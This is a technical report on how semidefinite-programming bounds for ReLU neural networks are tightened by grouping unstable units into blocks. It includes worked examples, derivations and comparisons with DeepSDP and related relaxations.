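# Grouping ReLU units into blocks of limited size in semidefinite verification of neural networks

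## Background: proving output bounds with a semidefinite program

Neural network verification aims to prove that a trained network stays within stated limits for every input in some set. Testing cannot prove this, because a network can pass thousands of tests and still fail on an input that nobody tried. Some proofs use semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation, and they give tighter bounds when the program includes relations between the network's hidden units. Networks of ordinary size have far too many of these relations to include them all. *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (Khalife, Farhood and Garoche, 2026) therefore splits the units into blocks of limited size and includes only the relations inside each block. The user chooses how large the blocks are and which units share one.

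### The question, and why an upper bound answers it

A feedforward network passes its input x through a series of layers. Each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer and adds a constant, its bias, to get its pre-activation, v. A ReLU (rectified linear) unit then outputs its post-activation, w = max(0, v). The network's output y is a final weighted sum with no ReLU applied.

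The verification question is how large a chosen linear function of y can get while x ranges over a given set. Brown, Schmerling and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming* that exact verification is NP-complete, so an exact method takes exponential time in the worst case. But most uses need only an upper bound on the maximum.

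Suppose a classifier labels an image as the digit 3, and an attacker may change each pixel by at most ε. The label is safe if, for each of the other nine digits, that digit's score minus the score of 3 stays below zero for every altered image. An upper bound of −0.2 on the difference proves this for a given digit, whether the true maximum is −0.3 or −5. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) reports such bounds for 1,000 test images and a network with hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 units, at ε = 0.1. An attack algorithm found errors on 9% of the images, and the semidefinite bound failed to certify 18%, so the true error rate under attack on those images is between 9% and 18%. A bound based on linear programming, which takes less computation, certified none of the images.

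Control engineers also use output bounds to prove safety. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, studied a network with hidden layers of 32 and 16 units that takes a state of two numbers and outputs a control action. A fixed linear rule then computes the next state from the state and action. They wanted a box around the origin that the state can never leave once it is inside. To prove this for a given box, they can bound the next state from above in several directions, which confines it to a polygon, and check that the polygon fits inside the box. The largest box for which they found a proof had a half-width of 0.65.

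In both cases an overestimate is safe, because it cannot make the check pass when the network is faulty. It can make the check fail when the network is fine, so a failed check is inconclusive. The bound is therefore more useful the tighter it is, meaning the closer it comes to the true maximum.

### Interval bounds and unstable units

Interval bound propagation gives the bounds that take the least computation. It starts with a range for every value in one layer. To find the upper end of a pre-activation's range in the next layer, it multiplies each positive weight by the upper end of its input's range and each negative weight by the lower end, then adds the products and the bias. The lower end uses the opposite pairing. The ReLU replaces any negative end with zero, and the calculation moves on to the next layer.

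A two-unit network from Raghunathan and colleagues shows what interval arithmetic loses. It has two inputs, x_1 and x_2, each ranging from −1 to 1, and two ReLU units with pre-activations v_1 = x_1 + x_2 and v_2 = x_1 − x_2. The output is the sum of the post-activations, w_1 + w_2. (The paper compares relaxations of this network in plots; the bounds given for it here and below are this report's own calculations.) Each pre-activation lies between −2 and 2, so each post-activation lies between 0 and 2, and interval arithmetic bounds the output by 4. The true maximum is 2. The first unit reaches 2 only when x_2 = 1 and the second only when x_2 = −1, so they cannot both reach 2 at once, but interval arithmetic does not account for this. Khalife and colleagues call this loss the wrapping effect and note that it worsens with depth.

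Even these crude intervals let the verifier simplify some units. If the upper end of v is zero or less, the unit outputs zero for every input in the set, so the verifier can delete it along with its bias and its incoming and outgoing weights. If the lower end is zero or more, w = v for every input in the set, so the ReLU is the identity. In both cases the unit is stable, and its nonlinearity disappears from the problem. For instance, adding a bias of 3 to the first unit above would move its range to between 1 and 5 and make it always active. Only the unstable units, whose intervals have a negative lower end and a positive upper end, need further description.

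Which units count as unstable therefore depends on how tight the bounds are. A loose interval can straddle zero even though the unit never switches. Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification*, use a tighter bounding method, α-CROWN, to find inactive units before they build their program. They add that finding all of them would be almost as hard as the original problem. Khalife and colleagues start from plain intervals and tighten them one layer at a time. They enclose each layer's post-activations in a polytope, then solve linear programs over it to get new ranges for the next layer.

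### From valid inequalities to one matrix inequality

A semidefinite program is a convex optimisation problem in which a matrix that depends linearly on the variables must have no negative eigenvalue. Verification fits this form because three short inequalities describe a ReLU unit completely:

w ≥ 0,  w ≥ v,  w(v − w) ≥ 0.

The first two inequalities make w nonnegative and v − w nonpositive, so the product in the third cannot be positive. The third requires the product to be nonnegative, so it must be zero, and w equals 0 or v. Since w is at least as large as both, it is their maximum, which is the definition of the ReLU. These inequalities are the exact scalar constraints. Each is a quadratic constraint, meaning an inequality of degree at most two that every input-output pair of the activation satisfies.

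A network with one input x between −1 and 1 and one unit, with v = x and y = w, is enough to show how such constraints lead to a proof (the example was calculated for this report). The aim is to prove w ≤ b for the smallest possible b.

Two facts are available. The input range gives 1 − x² ≥ 0, and the unit gives w(x − w) ≥ 0. Attach to each fact a nonnegative weight, its multiplier: τ for the input, λ for the unit. (The constraints w ≥ 0 and w ≥ x would have multipliers too, but here they can be zero.) Then add the term 2(w − b), which is positive exactly when the claimed bound fails:

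τ(1 − x²) + λw(x − w) + 2(w − b).

We then look for values of τ, λ and b that make this sum at most zero for all real numbers x and w, including pairs that the network could never produce. If such values exist, the bound holds. For any pair that the network does produce, the first two terms are nonnegative, so the last term must be at most zero, which means w ≤ b. Control theorists call this argument the S-procedure.

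The matrix enters because the sum is quadratic. Collect its coefficients in a symmetric matrix that acts on the vector (x, w, 1). The rows are

(−τ, λ/2, 0),
(λ/2, −λ, 1),
(0, 1, τ − 2b).

The sum is never positive if and only if this matrix has no positive eigenvalue, or equivalently, its negative has no negative eigenvalue. Since every entry is linear in τ, λ and b, minimising b under this condition is a semidefinite program. Its solution is τ = 1, λ = 2, b = 1. The matrix then has eigenvalues 0, −1 and −3, and the sum equals −(x − w)² − (w − 1)², which cannot be positive. The bound of 1 is also the true maximum. No multipliers can prove a bound of b = 0.9, because at x = w = 1 the first two terms are nonnegative and the last is 0.2, which makes the sum positive.

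The same method works for larger networks, with a longer vector that lists all the inputs, all the post-activations and the number 1. The pre-activations are weighted sums of these entries, so they don't need their own. Khalife and colleagues write the resulting condition, the main matrix inequality, as M_x + M_σ + M_y ⪯ 0, which means that the sum has no positive eigenvalue. The three matrices represent the input set, the activations and the output claim, respectively. Any other valid constraint, such as (v − l)(u − v) ≥ 0 for a unit whose pre-activation lies between l and u, can be added as another term with its own multiplier. Extra terms give the solver more ways to build a proof, so the best bound either improves or stays the same.

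### Why exact units still give a loose bound

The bound can be loose even for a single unit, although the three scalar constraints describe each unit exactly. If the input range in the last example is widened to run from −5 to 1, the true maximum of w is still 1, but the smallest b provable from the same constraints is 1.125. Adding the interval bound w(1 − w) ≥ 0 brings it back to 1 (own calculations). With two units, the looseness is harder to remove.

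Raghunathan and colleagues put 1, the inputs and the post-activations into one vector and form the matrix P of all products of pairs of its entries. P contains products such as x_1², x_1w_1 and w_1w_2, and also the plain values, as products with 1. The ReLU equation w² = wv is quadratic in the network's values but linear in the entries of P. The input constraints and the output are also linear in these entries. The only difficult requirement is that P have rank one, meaning that it comes from a single vector. Raghunathan and colleagues drop this requirement and ask only that P have no negative eigenvalue. Maximising the output over all such matrices is a convex problem, and the maximum is a valid upper bound because every activation vector the network can produce still gives an allowed P.

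Many of the extra matrices that this lets in are averages. Brown and colleagues explain the consequence: P is a sum of contributions from several vectors, and the program can impose the ReLU constraints only on the sum, not on each contribution. In the two-unit network the best matrix is the plain average of two imaginary cases (own calculation, rounded):

| Case | v_1 | w_1 | w_1(v_1 − w_1) | v_2 | w_2 | w_1 + w_2 |
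|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = (1, 1) | 2 | 1.71 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.71 | 2.41 |
| x = (1, −1) | 0 | 0.71 | −0.5 | 2 | 1.71 | 2.41 |
| Average | 1 | 1.21 | 0 | 1 | 1.21 | 2.41 |

A ReLU cannot produce either of the first two rows, since it outputs 2 when v = 2 and 0 when v = 0. But one row's violation is positive and the other's is negative, so they cancel, and the averages satisfy every scalar constraint. The relaxation therefore returns 1 + √2, about 2.41, while the true answer is 2. Interval bounds on the pre- and post-activations do not help this time, because the averages satisfy them too.

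The semidefinite bound is still tighter than the bound of 3 that linear programming gives for this network. Linear programming replaces each ReLU with a triangle, bounded above by the straight line between the two ends of its range. This treats the units one at a time, whereas the eigenvalue condition on P constrains them jointly to some degree. For networks with m units, d inputs and random weights of ±1, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the linear programming bound is at least md/2, while the semidefinite one grows no faster than m√d + d√m, up to a constant factor and with high probability. For a single unit in isolation, however, the triangle is tighter than the semidefinite relaxation.

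### Two derivations, and DeepSDP's constraints on pairs

We can find the same bound by searching either for the allowed matrix of products P with the largest output value or for the multipliers in the weighted sum of inequalities that give the smallest bound. Any valid multipliers give a bound at least as large as the output value of any allowed P, so the table above shows that no multipliers for those constraints can prove a bound below 2.41.

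The two searches are guaranteed to reach the same value when both problems are strictly feasible, which for the first means that it allows a matrix P with only positive eigenvalues. Ueda and colleagues found that this condition comes closer to failing as networks get deeper. They trained networks with 20 units per layer on shrunken images of digits and measured how far the allowed matrices stay from having a zero eigenvalue. The margin was around 0.00002 at two layers and indistinguishable from zero at ten. A high-precision solver finished 98% of the digit problems at eight layers, 18% at ten and none at sixteen. Any set of multipliers that satisfies the main matrix inequality is still a proof, but finding a good set becomes unreliable in deep networks.

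The product view came first, in the 2018 paper. Earlier that year, *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) presented a different semidefinite bound that covered only one hidden layer. Fazlyab and colleagues brought the multiplier view over from robust control and named their program DeepSDP. It accepts activation functions besides the ReLU and adds constraints on pairs of units, which the product-view relaxation lacks.

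These rest on a simple observation. All the units apply the same function, and the ReLU never rises faster than its input and never falls as its input rises. For two units i and j, then, the difference in outputs divided by the difference in inputs lies between 0 and 1. Written without the division, this is

(w_i − w_j)((v_i − v_j) − (w_i − w_j)) ≥ 0.

The inequality holds for any two units in the network, whether or not they share a layer. Multiplying it out and using w(v − w) = 0 for each unit gives w_i(w_j − v_j) + w_j(w_i − v_i) ≥ 0 (own calculation). Both products are nonnegative in a real network, but DeepSDP only requires their sum to be nonnegative. Brown and colleagues restate DeepSDP with a separate constraint for each product, which makes it look slightly stronger than it is.

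Fazlyab and colleagues compared DeepSDP with the 2018 relaxation on 100 random networks of each depth, all with ten inputs. They computed the exact values with mixed-integer programming and report them only for networks with up to two hidden layers.

| Hidden layers | Exact maximum | DeepSDP | 2018 relaxation | Linear programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.13 | 1.81 |
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 2.74 | 7.62 |
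| 3 | – | 11.08 | 12.21 | 50.60 |
| 5 | – | 218.8 | 266.3 | 3004.9 |

The DeepSDP and 2018 semidefinite bounds are nearly equal with one hidden layer, but with five the 2018 bound is about 22% larger. Because the comparison is between whole programs, it does not show how much of that gap comes from the pair constraints. Nobody knows how far either bound is from the true value at five layers. Brown and colleagues tested both relaxations on 100 random networks with a single hidden layer of ten units and found that DeepSDP was sometimes exact but the 2018 relaxation never was.

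Adding DeepSDP's pair constraint to the program for the two-unit network leaves the bound at 2.41, because the averages in the table already satisfy it: they give its left side a value of 1, which is above zero. Requiring (w_1 − v_1)(w_2 − v_2) to be nonnegative would rule out these averages. The product is never negative in a real network, because neither factor can be, but its average over the two imaginary cases is about −0.21 (own calculations). The bound therefore depends on which relations between units the program contains, as well as which units they join.

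A network with 100 hidden units has 4,950 pairs of units. Fazlyab and colleagues judged that there are too many pairs to relate them all, even in medium-sized networks. Most of the pair constraints in their experiments did not tighten the bound, and they left open how to tell in advance which ones would. Khalife and colleagues group the units into blocks, which keeps some pairs and drops the rest. Branch-and-bound verifiers can partition the input set instead, splitting it into smaller regions and bounding the output on each.

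## How the blocks are formed and added to the program

Khalife and colleagues keep the main matrix inequality of Fazlyab and colleagues and add new terms to its activation part, M_σ. Each new term relates the units of one block to one another. In order, the steps are:

1. Compute a lower and an upper bound for every pre-activation.
2. Delete the units that are always inactive, and replace the ReLU of the always active ones with the identity.
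3. Put the remaining units, the unstable ones, in a single list, layer after layer.
4. Split the list into blocks of at most s_max units. The user sets s_max, the block size limit.
5. For each block, create three matrices of unknown multipliers, Q1, Q2 and N2, and impose conditions on them that keep the block's term valid.
6. Add the terms of all blocks to the main matrix inequality, and minimise the bound b.

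### Where the blocks enter

Khalife and colleagues add the blocks to the final semidefinite program, which bounds the output, but not to the semidefinite programs in step 1. Those programs contain only the exact scalar constraints and the interval bounds. Khalife and colleagues judge that blocks would typically improve the hidden-layer bounds too little to justify the extra computation. Step 1 already requires one program for each face of the polytopes that tighten the intervals. Every unit needs at least two faces, one for its largest value and one for its smallest, so a layer of 50 units takes at least 100 programs (own arithmetic).

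The polytope can also include relations between units. Khalife and colleagues suggest adding faces that bound w_i + w_j and w_i − w_j above and below, which requires four more programs for each pair of units. Relating every pair in a layer of 50 units this way would require 4,900 extra programs (own arithmetic). A block instead relates its units inside one program, but makes that program larger.

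### The matrix for one block

Take a block of s units, and let v and w now stand for the lists of their pre-activations and post-activations. The block's matrix is

M_rep = M_1 + TᵀQ2T,

where M_1 has the rows (0, Q1) and (Q1, −2Q1), and T has the rows (−I, I) and (0, I). Here I is the identity matrix, Q1 is a diagonal matrix with one entry q_i per unit, and Q2 is a symmetric matrix with 2s rows. Khalife and colleagues take both terms from earlier work in control theory on the quadratic constraints that repeated ReLUs satisfy.

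The matrix is easier to read as the quadratic expression it stands for. T turns the list (v, w) into the list z = (w − v, w), and multiplying everything out gives

2 Σ q_i w_i(v_i − w_i) + zᵀQ2z.

The sum with Q1 handles each unit separately. It contains the product w(v − w) from the exact scalar constraints. This product is zero for every real ReLU, a property control theorists call complementarity, so its multiplier q_i can have either sign, whereas the multiplier of an inequality must be nonnegative.

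The part with Q2 relates different units. Suppose a block has two units with pre-activations v = (2, −1) and post-activations w = (2, 0). Then w − v = (0, 1) is the amount by which each ReLU raised its input, and z = (w − v, w) = (0, 1, 2, 0). An off-diagonal entry of Q2 multiplies a product of two entries of z, such as w_1w_2 or (w_1 − v_1)w_2.

To use the block's term in a proof, we need it to be nonnegative for every input the network can receive. The Q1 sum is always zero, so we only need zᵀQ2z to be nonnegative. The entries of z are never negative, because a ReLU satisfies both w ≥ v and w ≥ 0. It is therefore enough for Q2 to be copositive, which means that it is symmetric and zᵀQ2z ≥ 0 for every z without negative entries.

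The argument does not use the layer structure, so it works for any group of ReLU units, even units ten layers apart.

The main matrix inequality acts on ξ, the vector containing the inputs, the post-activations and the number 1, while M_rep acts on the v and w of a single block. A fixed matrix E, built from the network's weights and biases, converts ξ into v and w through Eξ = (v, w), so the term added to the main inequality is EᵀM_repE. Each block has its own E and its own multipliers. If a block spans two layers, its E contains weights from both.

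### Replacing copositivity with a condition a solver can handle

Copositivity is a weaker condition than having no negative eigenvalue. For example, the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) has eigenvalues 1 and −1, but it is copositive because its quadratic form, 2tu, is nonnegative whenever t and u are. A proof needs this matrix to use a product such as w_1w_2. Requiring Q2 to have no negative eigenvalue would also be safe, but it would exclude this matrix.

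Copositivity is hard to check. A computer can find the eigenvalues of a matrix quickly, but deciding whether a matrix is copositive is co-NP-complete, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. One exact test checks every submatrix formed by keeping some of the rows and the matching columns, looking for an eigenvector that has only positive entries and a negative eigenvalue. For a block of ten units, Q2 has 20 rows and therefore 1,048,575 such submatrices (own arithmetic). Checking them all tests only one candidate matrix, and the solver has to search among infinitely many.

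Khalife and colleagues use the standard way around this. They introduce another symmetric matrix, N2, and require that

- no entry of N2 is negative, and
- Q2 − N2 has no negative eigenvalue.

Then Q2 is the sum of N2 and a matrix S with no negative eigenvalues. The form zᵀSz is nonnegative for every z, and zᵀN2z is nonnegative when z has no negative entries, because it is then a sum of products of nonnegative numbers. So Q2 is copositive, and a semidefinite solver can handle the conditions on S and N2.

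The replacement may loosen the bound but can't make it wrong, because every Q2 it admits is copositive. Every copositive matrix with up to four rows splits into an S and an N2 of this kind, but some with five or more rows do not, and the replacement excludes those. Since Q2 has two rows per unit, the replacement can lose tightness only in blocks of three or more units (own deduction from these known facts).

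### A block of two units, worked through

In the two-unit network from the background section, with v_1 = x_1 + x_2 and v_2 = x_1 − x_2, the scalar constraints alone give an upper bound of 2.41 on w_1 + w_2, whose true maximum is 2.

Now put both units in one block. The following multipliers come from a calculation made for this report. Each diagonal entry of Q1 is √3/2. Q2 equals N2, and both are zero except for the two symmetric entries that multiply (w_1 − v_1)(w_2 − v_2), which are also √3/2. The two input constraints get the multipliers √3 and 1/√3. The weighted sum is then

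√3(1 − x_1²) + (1/√3)(1 − x_2²)
+ √3[w_1(v_1 − w_1) + w_2(v_2 − w_2)]
+ √3(w_1 − v_1)(w_2 − v_2)
+ 2(w_1 + w_2 − b).

The first line contains the input constraints, the next two lines are the block's term, and the last is the claim to prove. With b = 4/√3, the sum equals

−(√3/4)(w_1 + w_2 − 4/√3)² − (1/(4√3))(3(w_1 − w_2) − 4x_2)²,

which is never positive. This proves that w_1 + w_2 is at most 4/√3, or about 2.31.

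No other multipliers for this block give a tighter bound, even with the interval bounds added. The block closes about a quarter of the gap between 2.41 and the true maximum, using a single product of the two units. The user only decides that units 1 and 2 share a block, and the solver finds the multipliers. If the units were in separate blocks, the product (w_1 − v_1)(w_2 − v_2) would not be available, and the bound would stay at 2.41.

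### Two ways to form the blocks

Khalife and colleagues describe two ways to split the list. The simpler way is sequential. The first s_max units form one block, the next s_max units form another, and so on. Suppose one layer has seven unstable units, the next has six, and s_max is 5. The first block contains five units from the earlier layer, the second contains the remaining two and the first three from the later layer, and the third contains the last three. Whether a block crosses a layer boundary depends on where the count falls.

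The order of units within a layer is usually arbitrary, since renumbering them does not change what the network computes. Pruning can also change the blocks. For example, six units with s_max = 2 form the blocks {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6}. If a tighter interval then shows that unit 1 is stable, pruning removes it from the list and the blocks become {2, 3}, {4, 5} and {6}, with none of the original pairs left (own example). So when tighter local bounds improve the output bound, part of the improvement may come from the change in blocks.

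The alternative is to group units from the same layer if their incoming weight vectors point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures this as the dot product of two units' weight vectors divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. It is 1 for weights in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular weights and −1 for opposite ones. The calculation does not include biases. The measure makes little sense across layers, because units in different layers have different inputs.

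Khalife and colleagues say only that one can "prioritize block grouping for highly similar neurons", which leaves the actual procedure open. Four units in one layer, with two inputs and s_max = 2, are enough to show how much it leaves open (own example). Let their incoming weights be:

- unit 1: (2, 0)
- unit 2: (3, 4)
- unit 3: (4, 3)
- unit 4: (0, 1)

For units 2 and 3, the products sum to 3·4 + 4·3 = 24, and both weight vectors have length 5, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. The other pairs work the same way. There are three ways to split four units into pairs:

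| Blocks | Similarity within each block | Procedure that gives them |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2} and {3, 4} | 0.60 and 0.60 | Sequential |
| {2, 3} and {1, 4} | 0.96 and 0 | Take the most similar pair first, then pair what is left |
| {1, 3} and {2, 4} | 0.80 and 0.80 | Make the total similarity as large as possible |

The most literal way to follow the advice is to pair the most similar units first. This leaves units 1 and 4 in the same block, although their weights are perpendicular, and gives a total similarity of 0.96, lower than the 1.20 of the sequential blocks. Choosing the blocks to maximise total similarity gives 1.60. Both procedures "prioritise" similar units, but they have no block in common.

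Forming larger blocks requires rules for breaking ties and for deciding whether a new unit must resemble every member of the block, the average member or just one. For example, unit 3 is close to both unit 1 (0.80) and unit 2 (0.96), but units 1 and 2 are less close to each other (0.60). In experiments on a collision-avoidance benchmark, Khalife and colleagues set s_max to 10, but they do not say whether they grouped the units sequentially or by similarity, or how they broke ties.

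It is also unclear whether units should be grouped by similar weights. If two units have parallel weights, their pre-activations differ only by a scale factor and a constant, so the value of one fixes the value of the other, and a relaxation that ignores this might be much looser. But relating units with dissimilar weights can also help, although the evidence here is only one tiny network. The two units in the example with the bound of 2.31 have weights (1, 1) and (1, −1), so their similarity is 0. In a larger layer, grouping by similarity might well have put them in different blocks and missed the useful relation between them.

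### Any partition gives a valid bound

A poor choice of blocks cannot produce a false proof. The validity argument above holds for every group of ReLU units, so each block's term is nonnegative on all real behaviour of the network, and so is the sum of the terms. The partition affects only how tight the bound is and how much computation it takes. A user can therefore try several partitions and keep the smallest bound. (This assumes exact arithmetic. Khalife and colleagues leave the treatment of floating-point errors to future work.)

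Trying every possible grouping would require a separate run of the solver for each one, and just 20 units can be split into two blocks of ten in 92,378 ways (own arithmetic).

When s_max = 1, each block contains one unit and adds nothing to the scalar constraints. When s_max is at least the number of unstable units, one block can hold them all, and the program can use every product of two units that the construction provides. Merging two blocks never loosens the bound, because the solver can set the new entries of the merged Q2 and N2 to zero and recover the two separate terms.

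Raising s_max, however, can separate units that shared a block, which merging blocks never does. With six units in sequence, s_max = 2 gives {1, 2}, {3, 4} and {5, 6}, while s_max = 3 gives {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}. The larger blocks contain six pairs instead of three, but they separate units 3 and 4. If that pair mattered most, the bound could get looser even though the program has grown. Going from 2 to 4 avoids this, because {1, 2, 3, 4} and {5, 6} keep all the old pairs together. With sequential blocks on a fixed list, multiplying s_max by a whole number can therefore never loosen the bound (own deduction), but other increases might.

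## What a block adds and what it leaves out

Each block adds three matrices of multipliers, Q1, Q2 and N2, which make it hard to see which facts about the network the block adds. Most of these multipliers are unnecessary, because a block relates its units only through four short inequalities for each pair.

### Why the semidefinite part of Q2 can go

The relaxed conditions on a block make Q2 the sum of N2, which has no negative entries, and a matrix S, which has no negative eigenvalues. With z = (w − v, w) as before, the block's term is therefore

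2 Σ q_i w_i(v_i − w_i) + zᵀSz + zᵀN2z.

Suppose the solver has found multipliers that prove a bound b. The main matrix inequality then guarantees that the weighted sum of all terms is at most zero for all real inputs and post-activations. The part zᵀSz is never negative for any real values, so deleting it cannot raise the sum, and the remaining multipliers prove the same b. They are still allowed, because Q2 = N2 is the case S = 0. Replacing Q2 by N2 therefore leaves the best bound unchanged (own proof).

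A proof about the network needs facts that hold for the network's values but not for all numbers. The inequality zᵀSz ≥ 0 holds for every real vector z, so it carries no information about ReLUs.

What remains is zᵀN2z, a sum of products of two entries of z with nonnegative multipliers. The squares on the diagonal can go for the same reason as S. For two different units i and j, four products are left:

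- w_i w_j ≥ 0
- w_i(w_j − v_j) ≥ 0
- (w_i − v_i)w_j ≥ 0
- (w_i − v_i)(w_j − v_j) ≥ 0

These are the pair inequalities. N2 also contains w_i(w_i − v_i), the product of a unit with itself, but Q1 already includes that product with a multiplier of either sign.

Q1 has a small effect even in a block of one unit. Its multipliers can have either sign, so it turns the scalar constraint w(v − w) ≥ 0 into an equation. If we count that equation among the scalar constraints, as the rest of this section does, a relaxed block adds exactly the pair inequalities among its units.

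The matrix P of averaged products leads to the same conclusion. Ebihara, Waki and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis of Recurrent Neural Networks by IQC with Copositive Mutipliers*, state that the dual of the set of sums S + N2 is the set of matrices with no negative eigenvalue and no negative entry. A relaxed block therefore requires both properties of the matrix of products of entries of z. The first already holds because P has no negative eigenvalue, so the block adds only the requirement that the entries not be negative.

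Khalife and colleagues keep S in their program. Omitting it would remove one semidefinite condition per block without reducing tightness, although nobody has measured how much time that would save. *Stability Analysis of Feedback Systems with ReLU Nonlinearities via Semialgebraic Set Representation* (Nishinaka, Saeki and colleagues, 2024) omits S and uses an entrywise nonnegative matrix directly, because copositivity is intractable. The argument above also applies to that paper's stability test, so omitting S does not weaken the test.

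### The same inequalities in other relaxations

DeepSDP describes the ReLU by an infinite family of quadratic constraints, one for each choice of multipliers. Brown and colleagues had already reduced this family to a finite list of "atomic" constraints in a similar way. For example, αx + βy ≥ 0 holds for all nonnegative α and β exactly when x ≥ 0 and y ≥ 0, so those two inequalities can replace that whole family. Each N2 is likewise a nonnegative combination of matrices with a single pair of symmetric entries, and each of those matrices corresponds to one product.

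A block contains more than DeepSDP does for the same units because it has all four products separately, instead of only the sum of the two mixed ones.

Vahedi Noori, Hu and colleagues (2024) prove a more general version in *A Complete Set of Quadratic Constraints for Repeated ReLU and Generalizations*. It covers all the Zames-Falb constraints, a standard class, that follow from the ReLU's slope lying between 0 and 1. Adding these to Q1 and Q2 does not enlarge the set of available constraints, even with the relaxed form of Q2. DeepSDP's pair constraint is therefore redundant within a block, but a user could still add it between units of different blocks, where it is not redundant.

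A proof may exist only when the extra products are included. Nishinaka and colleagues tried to prove that a feedback system with two state variables and five ReLUs always settles at zero. Their test succeeded with the entrywise nonnegative matrix and failed with the slope constraints alone.

Brown and colleagues also define a relaxation that requires every product of two nonnegative quantities in the problem to be nonnegative on average. It includes the pair inequalities for all hidden units, as well as inequalities that multiply a unit by the distance to an input limit, such as w_i(1 − x_k) ≥ 0 when x_k is at most 1. These additional inequalities are just as valid, but blocks of any size leave them out. On the 100 small networks described in the background section, this relaxation usually gave the tightest bound and was often exact. The median gaps of the older relaxations, including DeepSDP,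 were orders of magnitude larger.

Removing the nonnegativity requirement from the program produced relative errors between 243 and 51,000, but this does not establish that the pair inequalities caused that improvement. In the paper's formulation, the same requirement also limits the average of x², so without it the input is no longer properly bounded (own deduction). The paper's restated DeepSDP omits the squared versions of the equations linking v to the previous layer. The original DeepSDP satisfies these automatically because it writes v as a weighted sum from the start. If the paper's experiments used the restated version, the comparison makes DeepSDP look worse than it is.

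### Two units with the same input

A network small enough to solve by hand shows when a pair of units matters. Let x range from −1 to 1, let both units have pre-activation x, and let the output be w_1 − w_2. The units are identical, so the output is always 0. The calculations in this example are this report's own.

The scalar constraints alone prove only that the output is at most 1/2. The proof takes multiplier 1/2 for 1 − x² ≥ 0, 2 for w_1(x − w_1) ≥ 0, and 1 each for w_2 ≥ 0 and w_2 ≥ x. With b = 1/2, the weighted sum is

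½(1 − x²) + 2w_1(x − w_1) + w_2 + (w_2 − x) + 2(w_1 − w_2 − ½) = −½(x − 2w_1 + 1)²,

which is never positive. No better multipliers exist, because the average of the following two imaginary cases satisfies all the scalar constraints and has output 1/2:

| Case | x | w_1 | w_2 | w_1 − w_2 | w_1(w_2 − v_2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Second | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | −1/2 |

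Unit 1 behaves correctly in both cases. Unit 2 outputs 0 when its input is 1, whereas a ReLU would output 1. The program allows this because it enforces w_2 ≥ v_2 only on average, and w_2 and v_2 both average 0. Neither interval bounds nor the triangle relaxation from linear programming rules it out.

The last column shows how a block catches the error. The pair inequality w_1(w_2 − v_2) ≥ 0 fails by 1/2. Another pair of imaginary cases, with w_2 = x, passes this inequality but fails w_2(w_1 − v_1) ≥ 0, so the block needs both. Adding the two and using w_i² = w_ix gives

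w_1(w_2 − x) + w_2(w_1 − x) = −(w_1 − w_2)².

The left side must be nonnegative on average, so w_1 and w_2 must agree in every case that contributes to the average, and the bound falls to 0. DeepSDP's constraint would be enough here, because it is exactly this sum.

The bound that the solver can prove with multipliers approaches 0 but never reaches it. If the two scalar equations and the two pair inequalities all get the multiplier μ, the weighted sum becomes −μ(w_1 − w_2)² + 2(w_1 − w_2) − 2b, which is never positive when b is at least 1/(2μ). A multiplier of 50 proves a bound of 0.01, and a multiplier of 5,000 proves 0.0001. In practice, a solver will therefore return a small positive bound and large multipliers.

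We can now flip the sign of one incoming weight, one outgoing weight, or both:

| Pre-activations | Output | True maximum | Scalar constraints | With pair inequalities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x and x | w_1 − w_2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| x and x | w_1 + w_2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| x and −x | w_1 − w_2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| x and −x | w_1 + w_2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The block can improve the bound only in the first row. In the second row, both units reach their maximum of 1 at x = 1, so bounding them separately does not loosen the bound. In the third, w_2 ≥ 0 reduces the problem to bounding w_1, which the scalar constraints do exactly. The fourth row is less obvious because each unit can reach 1, but not at the same time. The semidefinite program accounts for this without any pair inequality. The proof uses multiplier 1 for the input and 2 for each unit, which makes the weighted sum −(x − w_1 + w_2)² − (w_1 + w_2 −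 1)².

In this network, similar incoming weights matter only when the outgoing weights have opposite signs. Khalife and colleagues suggest using cosine similarity to form blocks, but it does not depend on the outgoing weights. It gives both of the first two rows a score of 1, although the block is essential in one and useless in the other.

Outgoing signs are not a general rule for whether a block lowers the bound. This example has a single input, no biases and one hidden layer. The two-input network from the earlier sections has perpendicular incoming weights and outgoing weights of equal sign, yet a block lowered its bound from 2.41 to 2.31. That block used the product (w_1 − v_1)(w_2 − v_2), which the present example does not need. In a deep network, a unit usually has several outgoing weights and may raise the output for some inputs and lower it for others, so it may not have a single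 sign to use.

### Comparing partitions before running the solver

Each block is a list of pair inequalities, so we can compare two partitions, A and B, by comparing their lists. If A's list contains B's, A's bound is at least as tight, so merging blocks never loosens the bound. A's list contains B's exactly when every block of B fits inside a block of A.

Without such nesting, neither the number of pairs nor the size of the blocks settles the matter. Take three copies of the two-unit network, each with its own input. Units 1 and 2 share the first input, units 3 and 4 the second, and units 5 and 6 the third. The output is w_1 − w_2 + w_3 − w_4 + w_5 − w_6, which is always 0 (own calculations):

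| Blocks | Pairs | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6} | 3 | 0 |
| {1, 3, 5}, {2, 4, 6} | 6 | 3/2 |
| {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6} | 7 | 0 |
| {1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6} | 15 | 0 |

The partition into two blocks of three has twice as many pairs as the first partition, but its bound is 3/2, the same as from the scalar constraints alone. The pairs don't improve the bound because the imaginary cases for one input can vary independently of those for the others. When they do, the average of a product such as w_1w_3 is the product of two nonnegative averages, so it satisfies the pair inequality automatically.

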